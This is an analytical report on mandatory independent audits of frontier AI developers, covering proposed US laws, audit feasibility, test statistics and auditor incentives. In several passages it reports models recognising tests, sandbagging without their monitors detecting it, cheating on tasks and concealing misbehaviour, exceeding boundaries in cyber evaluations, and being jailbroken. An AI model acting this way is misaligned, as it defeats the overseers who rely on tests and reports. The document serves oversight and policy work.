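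The U.S. House of Representatives bill takes a middle course. Calder's IVO would recommend a fix, and Calder would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do. The IVO would then have a week to state whether that was enough. The bill itself does not require Calder to make the fix, but it lets the Under Secretary write rules requiring corrective action in some circumstances. If Calder honestly reported that it planned to do nothing, the only immediate result might be the IVO's disapproval.

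If the catastrophic risk was imminent, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model's release, its development or its use inside the company. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Calder could demand a hearing and challenge a final order in court. Breaking an order could cost the company $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as one that is "present or impending", which leaves the Secretary considerable room for judgment.

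The same section would also restrain the government, because it would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. When an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models in June, the company had no established procedure for getting them released. Officials who cited such a risk to justify a similar freeze would have to give written reasons and let the company contest them. A developer might therefore prefer this law to the current situation, even though the law would let the government block releases.

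The bill does not meet all of Anthropic's conditions for displacing state law. Anthropic would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The bill's compute threshold is ten times higher, and it requires only the very largest companies to obtain an independent judgment of risk. The bill comes close to meeting Anthropic's demand that preemption cover only specified functions, and complying with it doesn't protect developers from liability. OpenAI's blueprint also opposes blanket protection from liability.

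### Why OpenAI and Anthropic came to support mandates

Anthropic had less of its position to change, since its main objection to SB 1047's audits was to the open-ended legal test attached to them. OpenAI's view of that audit clause is unknown.

The shift came partly because the proposals changed. SB 315 and the yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act test a company against its own framework, which removes most of Anthropic's 2024 objection. But SB 53's audit clause was just as narrow, and neither company publicly defended it in 2025, so the change in proposals can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic now also asks for an outside judgment of risk, which goes well beyond a compliance audit.

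Faster progress in AI could explain the companies' shift, since it fits their stated reasons and the timing. Less than two months after Claude Mythos alarmed the government in April 2026, OpenAI wrote that it saw early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI development, and that it expected this to increase competitive pressure. It wanted outsiders to measure that progress. Anthropic's framework covers automated research as one of four dangers, alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But a company's published reasons don't prove its motives, and models were also improving quickly in 2025, when neither company asked for mandatory audits.

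Safety incidents are a weaker explanation for the change in June. Most of the 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by mid-October dated from May or June. OpenAI published its blueprint on June 2, so only the May cases and the few earlier ones could have influenced it, and only if the company already knew about them. The blueprint doesn't cite any particular incident as a reason for the audits. Incidents could have influenced the September endorsement, because the Australian government learned that month of the breach of its Medicare portal, but nothing published links the two events.

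The hope of preemption is best documented for OpenAI. In August 2025 the company complained about a patchwork of state laws, and its blueprint asks Congress to displace state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework exists. OpenAI calls this approach, in which states develop the rules and Congress then adopts them nationally, "reverse federalism." This shows that OpenAI wanted preemption, but not that it accepted audits only to get it. It also backed SB 315, which displaces no other state's law, perhaps because it considers audits worthwhile in their own right or because it expects similar state laws to make a national one more likely.

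A desire to preempt state law is a poor explanation for Anthropic's position. Anthropic wants states to keep their powers unless Congress passes a law at least as strict as Anthropic's own proposal. Even then, the federal law would displace only state rules on the functions that Congress has expressly taken over. A company that mainly wanted to escape state regulation would have little reason to set such a demanding condition.

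Critics could also suspect that the two companies want to burden their competitors. A mandate would require fewer changes from a developer that already publishes risk reports and works with outside evaluators than from one that does neither, and both companies would benefit if rivals had to match their spending on safety. But a company trying to keep out startups would want low thresholds, and Anthropic would exempt developers that earn and spend less than its limits. OpenAI's blueprint also warns against unnecessary barriers for startups.

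The compute threshold Anthropic proposed in June is further evidence against a purely self-serving explanation. The threshold in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act excludes most of the Claude models released in 2026, while Anthropic's lower one would probably have covered many of them. The lower threshold would also cover more of Anthropic's rivals' models, so the proposal doesn't rule out a competitive motive.

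Low cost helps to explain why the companies could accept a mandate. A developer just large enough to need an IVO under the House bill would average about $1.7 billion in annual revenue. A $5 million audit, the illustrative figure used earlier, would cost 0.3 percent of that. Even if an IVO cost another $20 million a year, the total would be about 1.5 percent. But both companies had already acknowledged by 2025 that large developers could bear the cost of complying with such laws, so low cost does not explain why they changed their positions when they did.

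The next Congress could test OpenAI's support better than any of these dates. If a bill required audits but left state laws in place, the company's response would show how much that support depends on preemption.

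## Whether outsiders can audit a frontier model with present methods

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that OpenAI's blueprint relies on test methods, definitions and certified assessors that don't exist yet, and that creating them will take years. For example, there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, or how much AI speeds up its own development. Yet the Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes how companies already use outside assessors. Both accounts can be right, because checking whether a developer kept a promise is much easier than establishing that its model is safe.

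### What an auditor needs

An auditor needs criteria to judge against. In September 2026 no standard defined a rigorous AI audit, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* An auditor checking compliance can use the developer's own framework, but one judging whether Calder's filters are good enough has no comparable document.

The auditor also needs access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, the auditor sends queries and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and lets the auditor train the model further on chosen data. White-box access covers all of the model's internal calculations.

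Even black-box testing requires more access than a customer account provides. If Calder's public model doesn't answer a question about a pathogen, a tester can't tell whether the model is unable to answer or its safeguards blocked the answer. To find out, the tester needs a version without refusal training and the ability to turn off the filters. The tester also needs the finished product to check whether the filters work.

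Company records matter because a developer runs many models at once, some with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public one. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of one model can still lead to wrong conclusions about the company. Records of computing use, incidents and release decisions help an auditor find the other models. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is no more helpful than giving them none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He slightly overstates this, since Calder's auditor found the wrong version number in a log, though the auditor had to ask the staff how the mistake happened.

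Outside evaluators often have little time. The EU code treats 20 business days as adequate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had only one week. They write that evaluators given three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. But over a longer period, the developer may change the model so much that the evaluators end up testing a version nobody will use.

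Finally, audits need a secure facility that can protect confidential material and contain the model. Auditors who hold such material are targets for thieves. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026, which worked only for public models, and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that model activity had gone beyond the intended boundaries during cyber evaluations at two outside testing partners.

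Most of the protections for a developer's secrets during an audit are ordinary. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and give evaluators temporary accounts on a controlled interface that records everything they open. Evaluators can read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room, as bidders do before a merger. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer chip, could keep both the evaluator's tests and the developer's model secret. According to Brundage and colleagues, as of January 2026 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried enclaves only on small systems outside commercial use. Compliance audits can go ahead before enclaves improve.

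### The access evaluators have had

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5 before releasing it. Those testing its hacking and biology skills could try it with and without safeguards. Several organizations could also read its raw reasoning, the text a model writes while working toward an answer.

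To estimate the worst a malicious user could do with gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published, OpenAI trained a version of the model to be dangerous. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing outside reviewers its methods and results, and changed the procedure after hearing their comments. Reviewing an experiment takes far fewer resources than repeating it, but reviewers can catch only the flaws visible in what the company shows them.

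Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got the model to give forbidden hacking help across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so the fix was unverified.

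When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had access to the final version, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to questions about its internal practices. METR does not say how long the evaluation took. Under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

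Outsiders have also worked inside the companies. In work published in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In October, METR published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, done with an employee of Redwood Research, a safety research group. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels in which an auditor's access determines which conclusions the auditor can support. The cost estimates are rough.

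| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, raw reasoning, filters on or off, some internal documents | Gaps between paperwork and practice; abilities that take skill to draw out | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of test logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Problems in whatever the auditor didn't sample; hidden models; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
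| 3, high | Several years | All models and records, continuous monitoring, power to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the chips, unannounced inspections | Evasion methods nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 audits for all frontier developers and, in the near term, level 2 audits for the most advanced. They count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, among the first level 1 audits.

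Even the modest Illinois audit probably needs level 2. At level 1, Calder's auditor would read the testing policy, interview a few key staff and largely take the company's word that it had followed the policy. At level 2, the auditor could also read the test logs, where the older version of the model appeared. In January Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 audits to be possible by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets and auditors standardized their methods. By November METR had tried several parts of such an audit, including reading unredacted reports and attacking internal systems, but in separate exercises. Illinois audits don't begin until January 2028, which leaves time to combine them.

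The estimates also suggest that the $5 million audit in the earlier example was relatively expensive. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2 percent of revenue.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose specialists attack Calder's filters n times and never get through. The 3/n rule, applied earlier to trials with novices, limits how often such attacks could really succeed, and it is easy to derive. Let p be the true chance that any one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes at all is

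(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 5 percent, since a clean result would be even less likely at any higher value. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), so

np ≈ −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and therefore p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 clean trials, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, or it could be zero. If 50 people each made 100 attempts a year, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean five successes a year on average. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million clean trials.

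OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 99.79 percent success rate at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as web pages. If an attacker's independent attempts each succeeded the remaining 0.21 percent of the time, the attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once within about 330 tries. For jailbreaks, OpenAI also reports a stricter measure, under which the model passes only if it resists all n attempts.

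All of this assumes independent trials, which safety tests rarely are. Suppose Calder's 3,000 trials consist of 30 attack methods, each tried in 100 different wordings. If every wording of a method succeeds or fails together, the testers have really run 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Partial dependence also matters. With m wordings per method and a correlation of ρ between their results, a standard correction divides the number of trials by

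1 + (m − 1)ρ.

A correlation of only 0.1 makes this 10.9, so the 3,000 trials are worth about 275 and the bound rises to 1.1 percent.

Real attackers fit the assumption even less because they don't pick methods at random, but learn from each failure and share what works. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, everyone who learns it can use it repeatedly, and the average failure rate from earlier tests no longer reflects the danger.

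Trials can also miss unusual conditions. If the testers never tried very long conversations, or a tool Calder adds in December, all 3,000 trials have the same gap, and another 3,000 of the same kind would not close it. OpenAI added a similar caution to its system card a few days after publication, saying that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Deeper access would help testers find rare failures. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of beginning a harmful answer, testers need about 3,000 ordinary queries to be 95 percent sure of seeing it once. With grey-box access to the model's word probabilities, they could detect the same chance in far fewer queries. But an evaluator can also use those probabilities to work out details of the model's size and design, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, so developers have a commercial reason to withhold them. Testers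 also can't use the probabilities to learn how the model would behave in a situation nobody tested.

### Models that recognize a test

Tests are informative only if the model behaves in them as it would in ordinary use, and a model may behave well only because it suspects a test. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when it had reason to think high scores might block its release or lead developers to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly. However, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in 52 percent of these samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of suspecting an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition.

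An auditor could allow for this by discarding the trials the model recognized. If Calder's model recognized half of the 3,000 trials and behaved well in those regardless, only 1,500 would count, and the upper bound would double to 1 in 500. But the auditor has to know which trials to discard. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit lab Transluce, told Krywko that older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they recognized whom they were talking to, and that this is no longer visible in newer models. His team found that models answered more cautiously when they took the user for an employee of an AI company, though the effects were small on average.

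OpenAI found that when testers push GPT-6 Astra to underperform deliberately, it can do so without its monitors detecting it. This doesn't show that Astra is inclined to underperform, and OpenAI also found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions. But anyone certifying the model as safe would have to rule out that inclination, and reading its reasoning is no longer enough to do so.

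A better evaluation result can be harder to interpret. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat on tasks, and learned from OpenAI about cases where the model had concealed misbehavior. METR was somewhat reassured by how obvious the misbehavior was, since a company that catches this would probably catch something worse. It could become more worried if later models appeared to misbehave much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. Determining whether a model has improved or is hiding its misbehavior requires deep access to the company's internal systems, and METR considers it impossible in a traditional evaluation before release.

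Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behavior when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that sampling real conversations doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. An auditor could reasonably use tests to look for dangers that haven't yet appeared and logs of real conversations to check whether the model behaves the same way outside the tests.

### Scores that depend on the setup

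Modern evaluations test a model together with its harness, meaning the tools, prompts, memory and retry rules that let it work through a long task. Changing the harness or the computing budget can greatly change the result. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in its cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising. OpenAI concludes that such a score describes performance under one harness and budget, not the limit of what the model can do.

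Scoring can matter even more. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.4's horizon at first appeared to be about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers removed the successes it had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests.

METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested on the same harness. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95 percent interval 5 to 40), excluding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The estimate thus varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR scored the cheating, and METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement.

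METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The inference is reasonable, but it partly depends on OpenAI's own figures.

Standards would remove some of this uncertainty. OpenAI wants evaluators to report the harness, the budget, how they checked for cheating, and whether they meant to compare models, estimate a model's full ability or test its safeguards. Two auditors who followed such rules would be more likely to get the same score for the same model, but both could still miss an ability that a better harness would have drawn out.

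### Frequent releases and scarce auditors

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra system card on September 3, 2026. By the end of the month it had added appendices on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and on always-on agents built with Astra. An evaluator who started on the release date and took the EU code's 20 business days would have finished around October 1, with three more products still to evaluate.

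One evaluator can't keep up with the pace of frontier model releases. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists only two model evaluation reports from 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, though METR also reviewed risk reports and worked inside companies that year.

The number of people needed depends heavily on the type of audit, and testing every model release takes far more specialists than checking every company's compliance. As a hypothetical example, suppose six developers each need a yearly compliance audit that occupies one team for four months. Two teams could do all six. If each developer releases a major model every two months, and each release needs a month of testing by four separate teams, specializing in biology, hacking, autonomy and safeguards, then the 36 releases require 144 team-months a year, or 12 teams working without a break.

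Funding for audits looks easier to find than qualified auditors. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, enough to pay for about 70 level 2 audits at $1 million each, although METR has other plans for the money. Chiodo argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because nobody can audit a job they don't understand. He is probably right about judging safeguards, but an auditor can compare version numbers in a log without knowing how to train a model.

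The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight, because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts. Either way, the same few specialists would have to do much of the technical work, at least at first.

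### Which audits are feasible now

Compliance audits are feasible wherever a framework contains concrete promises. An auditor who can review logs and decision records and interview staff can establish whether the company ran a test, which model it tested, and who approved the release. The conclusion covers only what the auditor sampled, and a determined company could probably hide a model. BSA doubted that auditors would be ready even by 2030, which looks too pessimistic for compliance audits.

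Outsiders can also review a developer's written argument that its model is safe enough. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on March 12, a month after the date of the version it assessed. METR also criticized the survey behind Anthropic's conclusion about automated AI research, as described earlier. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR explains that the survey covered only 16 employees, and that Anthropic relied on it because the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. METR needed access and good judgment to identify that weakness, but it did not need new science.

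Auditors can also test safeguards by attacking them. This is most useful when an attack succeeds, because one working attack proves that a filter can be bypassed. If the attacks fail, the auditor can report the version tested, the methods, the hours spent, and the upper bound on the failure rate with its assumptions.

Nobody can yet certify that a frontier model is safe. An auditor would need to be confident that the model stays safe when attackers adapt and in conditions nobody has tested, even though it may recognize a test without showing it. More auditors and an agreed standard would help but would not solve these problems.

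The FRONTIER Act comes closest to asking for such a certificate. An IVO could competently review a developer's argument and attack its filters, but calling the safeguards "adequate" would also require a judgment that goes beyond the test results. Regulators could make the task more realistic by having IVOs state which version, uses and attacks each verdict covers, and by making the verdict expire when the developer substantially changes any of them.

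## Whether auditors paid by the audited company report honestly

An auditor who finds a problem still has to be willing to report it. Illinois and the White House accord both let developers choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues support a ban like Illinois's on payment that depends on the audit's result, but don't think it is enough, because an auditor may still expect future work or continued access to the company to depend on favorable findings. Factories, town councils and listed companies have had the same problem for decades, and researchers have measured its effects in several of these settings.

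### When honesty pays

Suppose an auditor can either do Calder's audit properly and report what it finds, or skip some of the work and give Calder a clean report regardless. Five quantities affect the choice:

- R is the profit the auditor expects from Calder in later years.
- k is how much a clean report, compared with a critical one, raises the chance that Calder rehires the auditor.
- c is what the auditor saves by skipping work.
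- q is the chance that someone catches a false report.
- L is what the auditor loses if that happens.

On average, a false report gains the auditor kR + c and costs it qL. Honesty therefore pays when

qL > kR + c.

Suppose the auditor earns a profit of $200,000 a year from Calder and could keep the work for five more years, so R is $1 million, ignoring interest. Calder would rehire it with 90 percent probability after a clean report and 40 percent after a critical one, so k is 0.5. Skipping the most tedious tests saves $100,000. The auditor therefore gains $600,000 from a false report. If the chance of getting caught is 5 percent, reporting honestly is more profitable only if getting caught would cost the auditor more than $12 million.

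Two changes could lower that figure. If a regulator assigns auditors at random, Calder can't choose next year's auditor, so k falls to zero. If a second team re-checks some of the auditor's work, q rises.

| Arrangement | k | q | Loss needed to make honesty pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder chooses the auditor | 0.5 | 5% | $12 million |
| Calder chooses, with re-checks | 0.5 | 20% | $3 million |
| Random assignment | 0 | 5% | $2 million |
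| Random assignment with re-checks | 0 | 20% | $0.5 million |

Much of L, the auditor's loss if it is caught being lenient, is business from other clients. A specialist with five other clients, each worth $1 million in future profit, has $5 million of business to lose, while a large firm with 50 such clients has $50 million. Large firms therefore seem more likely to report honestly, but only if clients leave an auditor caught being lenient. Clients that want an easy audit might prefer such an auditor.

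But Calder may want to hire a strict auditor if banks and hospitals trust a strict auditor's approval more, and k could then even be negative. How often this happens is an empirical question.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits. The plants hired and paid the auditors. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the state could decertify a firm that filed inaccurate reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

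In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator to test a reform in a sample of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the reform for two years and left the other 240 under the ordinary system.

Under the reform, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

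Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants audited under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75 and 100 percent of it.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
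| Re-check readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings, for all pollutants, falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent of the re-checks were over it. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the reform than at the others, so the improvement can't be explained by the reform attracting firms that were already more honest.

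The plants responded by polluting less, and about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, describes this as a 28 percent cut in air and water pollutants. In the paper, though, nearly all of the effect is in water, and the reduction in air pollution is small and not statistically significant.

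Compliance hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many of them stayed over the limit. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants also had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power more than 70 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent of the time for plants less than 50 percent over. Overall, the experiment found a large improvement in reporting, a moderate one in pollution and no clear one in compliance.

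Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package, so they can't tell how much each part contributed. Readings at the reformed plants jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it helped, but every auditor in the reform got it at the same time. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no re-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business if they weren't assigned at random.

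Gujarat kept only part of the package, introducing random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. As of 2019, nobody was re-checking readings on site, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Officials read the audit reports instead, which rarely reveals invented measurements. The 80 percent reduction came from the full package and may not hold for the reduced version. India's national audit rules also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

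### Evidence from other audits and inspections

Italy offers better evidence on the effect of random assignment alone. Italian mayors used to choose the professional auditors who oversee their towns' budgets. A 2011 reform replaced this with a random draw, which took effect in each town when its current auditor's term ended. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares towns that switched early with towns that switched later. The share of auditors who got a second term in the same town fell from 57 percent to 1 percent. Towns' budget surpluses rose by 8 percent and their debt repayments by 9 percent, mainly because they collected more property tax.

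The effect was stronger where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term and could still be reappointed. The model predicts this, since such an auditor had future fees to lose, but Vannutelli considers the evidence only suggestive. The reform also added almost 14,000 new auditors to the pool, and in small towns they account for most of the effect. The study measured how towns managed their money, which is closer to compliance with national budget rules than to honest reporting.

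Vannutelli also points out that auditors who aren't corrupt are still likely to be unconsciously biased toward whoever hires them, which the model doesn't account for. Fines do little against a bias that the auditor doesn't notice, but taking the choice of auditor away from the client removes one of its causes.

Studies of workplace safety measured harm directly. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. A US Department of Labor review rates the causal evidence as moderate because the researchers had to choose the comparison group themselves. *Improving Regulatory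 Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied randomly allocated federal inspections and found 9 percent fewer serious injuries over five years.

These inspectors worked for the government, not for the companies they inspected. The results are good evidence that outside scrutiny can prevent harm, but weak evidence about auditors paid by the company they audit.

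Multinational companies have auditors check whether the factories that supply them follow codes of conduct, and either the buyer or the supplier may pay for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 such audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the audit team had visited the supplier before, and when the auditors had less training or experience.

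The study measured what auditors reported, and it didn't assign payment at random. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may have better factories, and a team on its second visit may find fewer violations because the supplier fixed the earlier ones. *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (2016), by the same researchers, studied compliance and identified conditions under which monitoring is more likely to go with better labor standards.

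The United States tried a different remedy in financial auditing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, still lets companies pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt this and instead created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors' work and can punish them. In the model, this raises q and L but does not change k.

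Public oversight of auditors seems to have helped. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news once the oversight began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* found that auditors issued more adverse opinions on companies' internal controls after inspectors had reported more deficiencies in such audits. Some of these opinions went to companies that deserved them because their accounts contained misstatements. Audit fees also rose. Neither study measured fraud or investors' losses.

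The financial evidence is the best reason to think an audit can have value even when the client pays for it. The best reason to doubt that certification and the threat of decertification are enough comes from Gujarat, where the ordinary system had both but hardly anyone checked the auditors' work.

### What carries over to AI

An AI auditor has the same reasons to please a client or skip work as an auditor in Gujarat, but AI lacks some of the conditions that made the remedies work there.

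AI auditors have few possible clients. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's revenue. An auditor that worked only for the six companies that signed the White House accord, and earned the same from each, would get 16.7 percent of its revenue from each client, which exceeds even the 15 percent limit. It could stay under the limit by also auditing hospitals' or banks' AI systems, but its staff would have less time for frontier models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

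The threat of punishment is weaker when auditors are scarce. Forty-two audit firms took part in the first year of the Gujarat experiment, so the state could have managed without one of them. If only three firms can audit a frontier developer, a regulator that revokes one firm's license loses a third of its auditors. The auditors know the regulator will hesitate to do that.

Catastrophes are too rare to expose bad audits. Suppose nobody re-checks the auditor, and a false report comes to light only if the weakness it hid leads to a catastrophe, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Calder's auditor would then need to stand to lose more than $600 million for honest reporting to be more profitable, or more than $100 million under random assignment. A small specialist firm would go bankrupt long before it paid either amount, so larger fines wouldn't change its choice. Re-checks are therefore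 needed to expose false reports, as visible harm does elsewhere.

It is also hard to measure whether AI audits reduce harm, because there are so few cases to study. Levine and his colleagues could count injuries at hundreds of workplaces, whereas AI has only a handful of companies and has had no catastrophes. Less serious AI incidents are more common, but counting them could mislead. Levine notes that inspections often make companies keep better injury records, so recorded injuries can rise even if workplaces become safer. He and his colleagues therefore used workers' compensation claims instead. Reports of AI incidents could also rise after audits begin, and AI has no equivalent of those claims.

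The lack of agreed measurements is probably the most serious difference. In Gujarat, a second team could put the same kind of instrument in the same chimney. Two honest assessors of Calder's filters could reach different answers, as they did in the earlier example of a tenfold gap in estimated risk. Let e be the chance that a re-check wrongly condemns an honest report. An honest auditor then loses eL on average, and the condition becomes

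(q − e)L > kR + c.

With random assignment, q at 20 percent and no false alarms, a penalty above $0.5 million was enough. If the false-alarm rate e is 15 percent, the penalty has to exceed $2 million. At $2 million, an honest auditor would lose an average of $300,000 per audit to mistaken penalties, more than the $200,000 it makes from the work, so good auditors would turn the job down. Paying auditors for accuracy would have a similar fault, since they might report what they expected the re-checker to find.

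This problem mostly affects judgments of risk. Any competent second team that opened Calder's test logs would see the same outdated version number, and a successful attack on a filter is also easy to repeat. For facts like these, e is close to zero, and the Gujarat remedies could work almost unchanged. They help much less with a verdict that safeguards are adequate.

Honest reports also have little effect unless bad results carry consequences. Gujarat's moderately polluting plants were unlikely to be punished over an accurate reading, and they barely cut their pollution. With fines capped at $3 million, an honest audit in Illinois would have to influence developers mainly through publicity and lawsuits.

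### Choosing, paying and checking AI auditors

Random assignment has the strongest evidence behind it, from Gujarat and Italy. Anthropic has suggested it as an option for AI, along with pooled funding. Developers could reasonably object to handing their secrets to a firm they didn't choose, but giving them a veto would bring back the conflict of interest. Suppose there are four auditors and each of six developers can reject one. If all six reject the strictest, it gets no work, and the other three learn to be more lenient. A regulator could instead hear objections based on a specific conflict of interest or security failing.

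Auditors of AI developers should probably be assigned for longer than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and a frontier developer's systems are harder to learn than a textile plant's. A three-year term would remove the incentive to report favorably just as well as a one-year term, as long as the next random assignment didn't depend on what the auditor had reported.

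Assignment covers only the compulsory audit. If the same organization also sells Calder advice or voluntary testing, Calder can still reward it for a favorable report. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to keep auditing strictly separate from consulting. A nonprofit evaluator that takes no money can have a similar conflict if its research depends on the developer for early access to models.

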